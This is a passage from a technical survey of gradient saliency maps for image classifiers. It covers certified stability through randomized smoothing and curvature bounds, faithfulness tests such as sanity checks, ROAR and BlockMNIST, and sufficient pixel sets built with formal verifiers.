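where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, suppose σ is 0.15 and pixel i is in the top k in 84% of copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, the image has to move by about 0.15 before that share can fall to 50%. The vanilla map jumps at the border between two activation regions, but h̄ can't jump, because two nearby images have nearly the same distribution of noisy copies.

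The certificate therefore applies to the averaged map, which can differ from the vanilla one. In the two-pixel network, both units are off at (0.2, 0.45), so the vanilla map is blank. Noise with σ = 0.15 switches the first unit on in about 44% of copies and the second in about 5%, so the averaged map highlights pixel 1. A certificate for that pixel would be correct for the averaged map, but it wouldn't apply to the vanilla map that an analyst gets from a single backward pass.

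### Averaging sparsified maps

SmoothGrad, an existing method, averages the gradient over noisy copies to make maps look cleaner. Levine and colleagues first take absolute values and scale each copy's map so that its brightest entry is 1. Their certificate is a lower limit on how many of the top k entries stay in the top k when the image moves by a distance of at most ρ. Entry i is sure to stay at least as large as entry j if

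Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄_i) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄_j.

The factor 2 allows for one entry falling while the other rises. If k is 10 and fewer than 8 of the original top 10 remain, at least three other entries have moved into the top 10. The lowest-ranked of these was originally 13th or lower, and it must have overtaken one of the original top 8. If the inequality holds between the 8th and 13th entries, this cannot happen, so at least 8 remain. The printed theorem uses the 12th entry, which is safe but slightly too strict. For full overlap, it would compare the 10th entry with itself and always fail. The paper's proof supports using the 13th.

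In practice, one has to estimate the averages from q noisy copies. With probability p, all n estimates are within

c = √(ln(2n/(1 − p)) / 2q)

of the true values. SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies give c = 0.395 for a 224-by-224 colour image and p = 0.95, so two entries would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces c to 0.031. Even then, the guarantees for photographs were close to worthless.

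Sparsifying solved this by setting the brightest entries of each copy's map, for example the top 10%, to 1 and all others to 0 before averaging. The average is then the share of copies in which a pixel was among the brightest. In the two-pixel network, around (0.6, 0.2) with σ = 0.15, about 83% of copies have the map (2, 1) and 17% have (0, 3). Scaling turns these into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), whose average is (0.83, 0.59). Sparsifying with k = 1 turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose average is (0.83, 0.17). Ignoring sampling error, the wider gap raises the certified radius for pixel 1 from 0.054 to 0.141. The larger radius equals the distance to the line where the vanilla map changes, so smoothing does not make the top pixel more stable here.

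In photographs, the main problem seems to be a few extremely bright entries that push all the others towards zero. Levine and colleagues also tested a milder form of sparsification that keeps intermediate values. It gave almost no guarantee until they set the brightest 1% of entries to 1, and then it did nearly as well as full sparsification.

They computed these certificates for a ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet photographs, with k equal to 20% of the entries and ρ = 0.03. This tiny distance allows a single colour value to change by less than 8 brightness levels out of 255, or every colour value by about a fiftieth of a level. The certificate can understate how stable a map is. When they attacked maps of small CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging squared gradients resisted the attacks about as well as their own method, although the best certificate for squared gradients on ImageNet covered only 0.023%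 of the top entries.

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended the top-k guarantee to other ways of measuring the change, including the largest change in any pixel. They report that the top entries of their maps were about 10% more robust to attacks than those of earlier methods.

### Voting on each pixel

An overlap certificate gives one number for the whole image and doesn't identify the pixels that stay. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* certifies pixels individually, using a method designed for segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel of a picture as road, car and so on. It works as follows:

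1. Add Gaussian noise to the image to make 100 copies, and compute a map for each.
2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, count the votes for the likelier answer.
4. Certify that answer if the votes show that its true share exceeds a threshold τ. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified radius is R = σ·Φ⁻¹(τ), or about 0.10 for σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) introduced the segmentation method in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* and found that one unstable pixel could ruin the certificate for a whole image unless the method could abstain.

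Certifying a 224 by 224 pixel photograph takes 50,176 of these tests, and the chance of even one false certificate must stay below the error rate α, here 0.001. The simplest correction gives each pixel an equal share of α. A pixel then needs at least 96 of the 100 votes, although τ is only 0.75. Fischer and colleagues prefer Holm's correction, which becomes less strict as more pixels pass. For τ = 0.95, a pixel would need about 346 unanimous votes, so 100 are too few. This explains why the certified share fell to zero for all attribution methods when the researchers raised τ to 0.95 without adding copies.

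The 99.9% refers to the random draw of the noise. If someone repeated the procedure 1,000 times on one image, on average at most one run would certify any pixel wrongly. When a run is right, its certificates hold for every image within the radius. However, the error rates add up over images, so the chance of at least one false certificate among 100 images can be nearly 10%.

The theorem in both papers is slightly too strong. It implies that a certified pixel stays certified at every image within the radius, but the proof only shows that the majority vote doesn't flip. At (0.6, 0.2), pixel 1 gets 83% of the votes, which is enough for a certificate with τ = 0.75. At (0.67, 0.27), which is within the radius, it still wins the vote but with only 61%, so the method would abstain.

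### How the plain gradient did

The researchers tested twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence. The noise levels were 0.15, 0.25 and 0.33, which give radii of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22.

For maps computed at the input pixels, the plain gradient had almost no certifiable pixels. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the image did equally badly. Noise with σ = 0.15 moves a colour photograph by about 58, nearly 600 times the certified radius, so each noisy copy probably has a very different activation pattern. Few pixels can keep their place in the ranking in 96 of 100 such copies.

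The few gradient pixels that passed certification were in sensible places. In a second test, the researchers combined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how many of the pixels certified as important lay in the photograph of the chosen class. At the input layer of ResNet-18 with radius 0.10, the plain gradient scored highest of the five methods based on back-propagation, which include layer-wise relevance propagation.

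The researchers also differentiated with respect to the network's last spatial layer and enlarged the result to image size. The plain gradient then had one of the highest certified shares on the convolutional networks, but its maps were almost constant grid patterns, which the researchers attribute to max-pooling. In the test with four photographs, it did no better than chance. In their examples, every pixel is certified as unimportant with K = 50, which is possible only if many values tie, since otherwise half the pixels in each copy would count as important. As with other stability claims, a useless map can therefore have a high certified share.

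Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE had the best balance of stability and localisation. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes. It needs 6,000 masked images per map, so smoothing over 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 runs of the network. The plain gradient needs only 100 forward and backward passes.

### Bounding the change with second derivatives

A different approach keeps the original map and estimates how far it can move. In 2023, Wang and Kong, in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, proposed the limit

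‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ξ·ε for all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ξ is the largest singular value of the map's own derivative. For a saliency map, this derivative is the Hessian, and the limit is the one that Wang and colleagues had stated in 2020. If each pixel may change by up to ε instead, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so they use a looser formula.

Wang and Kong replace each ReLU with a softplus because the limit requires a twice-differentiable network. The limit also requires the map to change linearly throughout the neighbourhood, which they consider a weak assumption for networks trained to resist attacks. The assumption fails on the softplus copy of the two-pixel network with β = 10. At (0.6, 0.2), ξ is about 4.2, so the copy's map should move by at most 0.89 on the way to (0.75, 0.35). It moves by 1.73, and the original ReLU network's map moves by 2.83.

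Wang and Kong also found violations in their tests with integrated gradients, where up to 6.2% of attacked maps lay outside the limit, depending on the network and dataset. They therefore measure the change at one point in the direction where the formula predicts the largest effect, and raise the limit if the measured change exceeds it. No attacked map exceeded the corrected limit in their tests, but this doesn't prove that none can. The correction also checks only one of two opposite directions. In the two-pixel example, checking the wrong one leads to (0.45, 0.05), where the map has moved by only 0.32, so the faulty limit would stay at 0.89.

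A year later, the same researchers called this method approximate and too slow for large images. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) instead average the map over noise drawn uniformly from a ball. They give a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the smoothed maps of two nearby images. Their method takes about 15 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a ResNet-50, and the limits range from 0.17 to 0.30. A limit of 0.30 allows the maps to differ by an angle of 72 degrees, which is more than the jump from (2, −1) to (0, −3).

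Even these weak limits are not guaranteed, because the formula assumes that any change in the smoothed map is at right angles to the map. For a one-pixel image with the score |x − 0.5| and noise of up to 0.2 in either direction, the smoothed gradient is −0.95 at x = 0.31 and 0.95 at x = 0.69. The cosine similarity of these opposite gradients is −1, but the formula gives a minimum of 0.45. The 2023 paper converts distances to angles correctly, and its conversion gives no guarantee if the map can change by more than its own length. For photographs, the noise balls around two images at the tested distances hardly overlap, so the argument does not rule out such a large change.

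### Choosing between the methods

| Network | Method | Result | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens to a few hundred ReLUs | Exact encoding or a search through regions | Exact answer about the vanilla map | About a minute for 60 ReLUs with an exact solver, with exponential growth in the worst case |
| Up to roughly a million parameters | Interval or linear bounds | Sound but loose limits on the vanilla map | About four forward passes for intervals, half a minute for linear bounds on a six-layer network |
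| Photograph classifiers | Randomized smoothing | Probabilistic certificate for a smoothed map | 100 to 8,192 forward and backward passes |

The sizes are approximate because training matters as much as the number of parameters. Deterministic bounds, such as the intervals of Wicker and colleagues, work best on networks trained to keep the bounds narrow. Training with a smoothing layer, as Bhusal and colleagues do, can make a map more stable but doesn't certify it.

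Exact and interval methods can cover a box in which every pixel changes, while most smoothing certificates cover a Euclidean ball. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the ball needs a radius of about 1.5 to allow every value to change by one brightness level. With τ = 0.75, that radius requires noise with σ of about 2.3, more than twice the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise the noisy copies. Someone who needs to cover that box has to use a smaller network or accept a much weaker claim.

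A smoothing certificate doesn't show that the vanilla map of a large network meets its specification. One option is to compute the distance from the image to the nearest border of its activation region, since the gradient of a logit can't change within that region. Levine and colleagues describe an earlier method by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that does this for ReLU networks, though the distance is likely to be very small in a large network. Another option is to allow only one or two kinds of change to the image, such as brightening, and check the activation regions those changes pass through. If neither is practical, the engineer can show analysts the smoothed map instead, so that the certificate applies to the map they read.

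## Whether the highlighted pixels explain the prediction

A program that returned the same picture for every image would pass any test of top-k stability, because its highlighted pixels would never change, but it would not explain any prediction. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that even a map with the same value at every pixel meets several proposed conditions for a good explanation. Its values can add up to the network's output, they vary smoothly with the image, and two networks that compute the same function get the same map.

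Stability is therefore no evidence that a map is faithful, meaning that its highlighted pixels are the ones the prediction depends on. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has a correct map to compare with. Researchers instead scramble the network, remove pixels, or build images in which they know which pixels matter. Most of these tests date from 2018 to 2021, and later studies have found flaws in some. A verifier can settle one exact version of the question, whether the highlighted pixels alone determine the label.

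### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains a network should at least change when the network does. They replaced the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, from output to input, and compared the map at each step with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

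The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which uses the same backward pass but sets negative derivatives to zero at every ReLU, failed the first because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Those maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Two methods that multiply the gradient by the image fell in between. After several layers were randomised, the bird in a photograph was still visible in their maps, but the signs of the entries no longer matched those in the original map.

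It is unsurprising that the gradient passed, because the formula ∇s = w·D2·W2·D1·W1 contains the weights of every layer, so changing any of them normally changes the map. Passing rules out only a crude kind of failure, since a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and highlighted random pixels would also pass.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can decide the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network's map should highlight it, and the map of an untrained network with random weights may well do the same. Similar maps then don't show that the method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only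 the photograph from a particular group of classes determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the untrained network's maps covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave this result.

Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example images that they judged by eye. It shows that the same method can pass or fail depending on the task, but it doesn't overturn the finding that guided backpropagation barely reacts to random weights on ordinary photographs. They conclude that the requirement may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones, which also makes the gradient's pass weaker evidence in its favor.

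### Removing pixels and retraining

If the highlighted pixels matter, a classifier should do worse without them. The simplest test greys them out and measures the drop in accuracy, but the network was not trained on images with holes and may fail because of them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that greying out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information the classifier needed was still there.

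Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore trains a new network from scratch each time pixels are removed. It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, trains the network on the result and measures its accuracy. A better map should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues repeated each training run five times on ImageNet, a dataset of food photographs and a dataset of bird photographs.

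The plain gradient did worse than a random ranking at every level on all three datasets. This result is slightly misleading for the usual saliency map, which ranks pixels by absolute value. Hooker and colleagues apparently ranked them by the signed derivative, which puts strongly negative entries at the bottom. When they squared the derivatives, which gives the same order as absolute values, the ranking did slightly better than random. That is still poor for a method with access to the trained weights. Averaging squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image did far better.

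Retraining also has drawbacks. The new network is not the one that produced the maps, and it may rely on pixels that the original ignored. It can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, if the missing pixels trace the outline of a bird, the network may recognize the bird from that outline.

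Song, Cha and Seo found another problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, current version 2026), which is that ROAR gives better scores to maps whose highlighted pixels form solid patches. A network retrained on bird photographs had 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Removing scattered pixels does little damage because their neighbours carry much the same information.

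Blurring a map makes its highlighted pixels clump, but it can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Song and colleagues nevertheless found that a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. On ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's flaws, the blur improved the score in 78 of 81. Some of the improvements were small.

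They also prove that a map can score better after losing all its information about the network. Suppose an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of pixel 1. One map highlights the pixel the network uses, which varies from network to network. Another always highlights pixel 1. The second map contains no information about the network, but it gets the better score because removing pixel 1 always removes the information needed to predict the label.

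This bias casts doubt on the methods that did well in Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, since they tended to remove whole objects. But it doesn't account for the plain gradient's poor result. The gradient did little or no better than the random ranking, even though the random ranking removes scattered pixels, which the benchmark penalises as heavily as anything.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used retraining for a more direct comparison. They trained one network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest absolute gradients and another on images that kept only those with the smallest. If the map is faithful, the first network should be more accurate. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest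 gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. The first network was more accurate when they used a small fully connected architecture on photographs of house numbers, so the failure isn't universal. Part of the failure may come from the shape of the masks, because the comparison still depends on which pixels remain next to each other.

### Planting the answer in the image

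Shah and colleagues avoided the problems of pixel removal by building images in which they knew which part determined the class. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks were clearly using the digit.

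The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the same kinds of networks highlighted only the digit. They call the effect "feature leakage", because the map for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images.

Even for a simple classifier, a gradient map can fail to show which pixels decided the prediction. Suppose an image has ten positions. One of the first five contains 1 or −1, the other nine contain 0, and the label is the sign of the non-zero value. A classifier that adds up the first five positions is always right, and its gradient is 1 at each of them for every image. The map therefore narrows the answer down to five positions but doesn't show which one decided the label. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer can have the same flaw, although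 such a network is flexible enough to avoid it. In their experiments, networks with 10,000 hidden units gave all five positions equal weight.

The gradient is correct in this example, because putting a 1 into an empty position would raise the score. But it describes what would happen if the image changed, and a person reading the map usually wants to know what in the present image led to the prediction.

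This matters for containment claims, which require the highlighted pixels to lie on the object. In BlockMNIST, the object is indisputably the block with the digit, yet an ordinary network would probably violate containment on almost any image. An engineer who trusted the counterexample would wrongly conclude that the network relies on the pattern of lines. The reverse error is also possible. The maps of the ten-position classifier never change, so a verifier could prove them perfectly stable.

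### Disagreement between the measures

Measures of faithfulness often disagree, so combining several may not settle the matter. Tomsett and colleagues compared three on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using one convolutional network, four saliency methods and an edge detector. The first measure is how quickly the network loses confidence when the most highlighted pixels are changed first. The second starts with the least highlighted pixels, where changes should have little effect. The third is the correlation between the effect of changing each pixel on its own and that pixel's value in the map.

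The first two measures ranked the methods in opposite orders. Edge detection, which ignores the network, was among the best methods when the least highlighted pixels were replaced first. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour also changed the ranking on the first measure. Even a single measure ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. The highest agreement between images was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Statisticians often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues stress that these results come from one network and show only that such measures can be unreliable.

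Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a broader study, *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*. They argue that existing evaluations rest on unstated assumptions and don't allow a fair comparison between saliency methods. They also conclude that the maps reveal too little about how accurate a network is, how it relates one class to another, and how changes to the image affect it.

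BlockMNIST is the strongest evidence against the plain gradient, because we know which part of the image determines the label, and blanking the rest confirms what the network uses. The retraining results are weaker evidence because they depend on a biased benchmark, and no measure of faithfulness is reliable enough to rank the plain gradient among other methods.

### How training changes the map

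The same network architecture can produce much better maps after different training. When Shah and colleagues trained networks to resist adversarial attacks, the maps on BlockMNIST highlighted only the digit. The retraining comparison also became positive on all four datasets, and it generally improved with stronger training attacks.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to explain why the maps of robust networks look clearer. They define the alignment between an image x and its gradient g as

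|x·g| / ‖g‖,

which is large when the signed map resembles the image. If the score is simply g·x, the alignment equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary, so greater robustness means greater alignment. In the two-pixel network, the image (0.6, 0.2) has the gradient (2, −1), and both quantities are about 0.45. Where the score has a constant term as well, the two can differ.

To test the idea, they trained networks with different penalties on the size of the loss gradient. On ImageNet, networks with higher typical robustness also had higher typical alignment. But within any one network, images farther from the boundary didn't visibly have better-aligned maps. For handwritten digits, images farther from the boundary did have better-aligned maps in the example they plot, although typical alignment stopped rising once the networks were fairly robust.

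Alignment measures how closely a saliency map resembles the image, not how faithfully it explains the prediction. For an image of a given length, a map that copies the image has the largest possible alignment, yet it doesn't depend on the network at all. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

In work from March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with a blurring step inside the network and measured several properties. Each cell below gives the results for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with blurring, in that order. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

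| Plain gradient | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Sparsity of the map (higher is sparser) | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Change in map relative to change in logits (lower is steadier) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

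Adversarial training thus makes the maps sparser, but they change more for a given change in the logits. Even with blurring, they remain slightly less steady on this measure than maps from ordinary training on all three datasets. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy by around ten percentage points on two datasets and thirty on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, and the scores for the three kinds of training differed by at most 0.04 on clothing and CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, blurring raised the score from 0.13 to 0.19, but ROAD gives higher scores to solid patches, so the gain could partly reflect the shape of the new maps.

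Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network had produced them. Their average agreement that a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. Their average agreement that the map made them trust the classification was 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students found the map from the network with blurring the easiest to understand.

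The study shows which maps people find convincing. The students weren't asked to predict what the network would do or to spot a wrong prediction, so the study can't show that they understood the network better. They also trusted classifications more when they came from networks that were about ten points less accurate.

### Holding the highlighted pixels fixed

Formal verification offers a precise test that needs neither retraining nor human judgement. Hold the highlighted pixels at their present values, let all the others vary, and ask whether the label can change. If S is the highlighted set and x0 the original image, the claim is

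for all x with x_i = x0_i for i in S, and |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for i outside S: the label of x is the label of x0.

A set of highlighted pixels is called sufficient if fixing them at their original values guarantees the predicted label, however the other pixels vary within their allowed ranges. This claim concerns only the label, so an ordinary verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check it without any constraints on the gradient. The input region is a box with zero width along the highlighted pixels.

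In the two-pixel network, the map at (0.6, 0.2) highlights pixel 1. With x1 held at 0.6 and x2 free to take any value from 0 to 1, the verifier can return x2 = 1. Both units are then on, and the score is

s = (2·0.6 − 1) − 2·(0.6 + 1 − 1) = 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.

The label changes to B, so pixel 1 is not sufficient to determine the label, although the map highlights it for every image within 0.05 of this one. The score is 0 at (0.1, 0.2), so pixel 2 isn't sufficient over the full range either, and only the two pixels together determine the label.

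For small changes, however, sufficiency and the gradient are closely related. Suppose the whole box lies in one activation region, where the score is linear, and ignore the limits on brightness. The free pixels can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of their absolute gradients, so S is sufficient exactly when

s(x0) > ε · Σ_{i outside S} |g_i|.

Fixing the pixels with the largest absolute gradients keeps this sum small with as few fixed pixels as possible. The top k pixels of the saliency map are therefore the best k pixels to fix. With more than two classes, this holds separately for the map of each logit difference.

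Even the best small set of highlighted pixels can't guarantee the label when the rest of the map is faint but large, unless the score is very high. In the earlier example, the object has 5,000 pixels with an absolute gradient of 1, and the background has 45,000 pixels with 0.2. If every pixel changes by one brightness level out of 255, the score can fall by about 55. Fixing the top 1,000 pixels reduces this only to about 51.

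The relation breaks down when the box crosses into other activation regions. The linear rule predicts that pixel 1 of the two-pixel network is sufficient over the whole range of x2, because the score would fall by at most 0.8 from its value of 1. In fact, the second unit switches on at x2 = 0.4, and the score reaches zero at x2 = 2/3. The answer therefore depends on the radius:

| Radius ε around (0.6, 0.2) | Smallest set that secures label A |
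|---|---|
| below 0.333 | no pixel needs to be fixed |
| 0.333 to 0.467 | either pixel alone |
| 0.467 to 0.5 | pixel 2 alone |
| 0.5 and above | both pixels |

At radii between 0.467 and 0.5, the pixel that the map ranks second is sufficient and the highlighted one is not. At small radii, the label stays the same even when every pixel varies, so a verifier would certify any highlighted set as sufficient, however badly chosen. A certificate of sufficiency therefore means little unless the proof fails when the highlighted pixels can vary too.

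### Explanations built by a verifier

A verifier can construct its own sufficient set of pixels instead of checking one highlighted by a saliency map. The usual procedure starts with every pixel fixed, then frees them one at a time, keeping a pixel free only if the verifier can still prove the label. The pixels still fixed at the end form a sufficient set, which is minimal because freeing any one of them would allow the label to change. It need not be the smallest such set, because the result depends on the order in which the procedure tries the pixels.

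This takes one query per pixel, which is slow. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed it up by running most queries on a smaller network. They merge units that behave alike and account for the error with intervals, so any set sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. When a proof fails, they test the counterexample on the original network. If it changes the label there too, the pixel has to stay fixed. Otherwise they split some merged units and try again.

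On handwritten digits, this cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds. When they stopped after 100 seconds, the fixed set contained 204 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard procedure. For small photographs and traffic signs, the full computation took from about 20 minutes to nearly three hours per image. They also checked Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that look for sufficient sets by sampling. At most 25% of the sets these methods produced for digits were sufficient, and at most 3% for CIFAR-10. They did not test gradient maps, but these results are a reason not to assume that an unverified set of pixels is sufficient.

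When a verifier runs out of time on a pixel, as often happens with larger networks, the standard procedure keeps that pixel fixed as a precaution. The set of fixed pixels can then cover most of the image, and it doesn't distinguish decisive pixels from those the verifier couldn't resolve. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) therefore sorts pixels into three groups. Invariant pixels can vary together without changing the label. Counterfactual pixels are those for which the verifier has found an actual change of label. The remaining pixels are unknown.

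Unknown pixels stay free while the verifier tests the others, which makes a change of label easier to find. In a small example with nine medical measurements, the standard procedure fixed measurements 6, 7 and 9, although it had timed out on 7 and 9. The new procedure left 7 free as unknown and then found label changes for 6, 8 and 9. The guarantee still requires 6, 7, 8 and 9 to stay fixed, but an analyst can now tell the three measurements shown to affect the label from the one that remains unknown.

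On image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard procedure found no counterfactual pixels in hours of computation per image, but the new procedure found some. In one example, these pixels showed a recognisable way of turning the digit into another. The networks were trained to be easier to verify, so the method may not work as well on an ordinary network of the same size.

These explanations can also differ from those based on gradient rankings because the procedure frees pixels in a different order. De Palma and colleagues let each pixel vary alone, compute a lower bound on the winning class's lead, and free the pixels with the highest bounds first. A gradient ranking would free those with the smallest derivatives first. For the two-pixel network with ε = 0.45, the score can fall to 0.1 if only pixel 1 varies and to 0.05 if only pixel 2 does. With these exact bounds, the procedure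 frees pixel 1 and returns pixel 2 as the explanation. If it used the gradient order instead, it would free pixel 2 and return pixel 1, although both explanations are sufficient and minimal.

A verified explanation can also miss the pixel that produced the label. For example, the classifier that adds up the first five positions might receive an image with 1 in the first position and 0 elsewhere. If each position may change by up to 0.22, the label can change when all five are free, but not when any one of them is fixed. A procedure that frees positions from left to right would therefore return the fifth position, which contains 0, even though the 1 in the first position produced the label. Its proof would still be correct, because fixing the fifth position guarantees the label.
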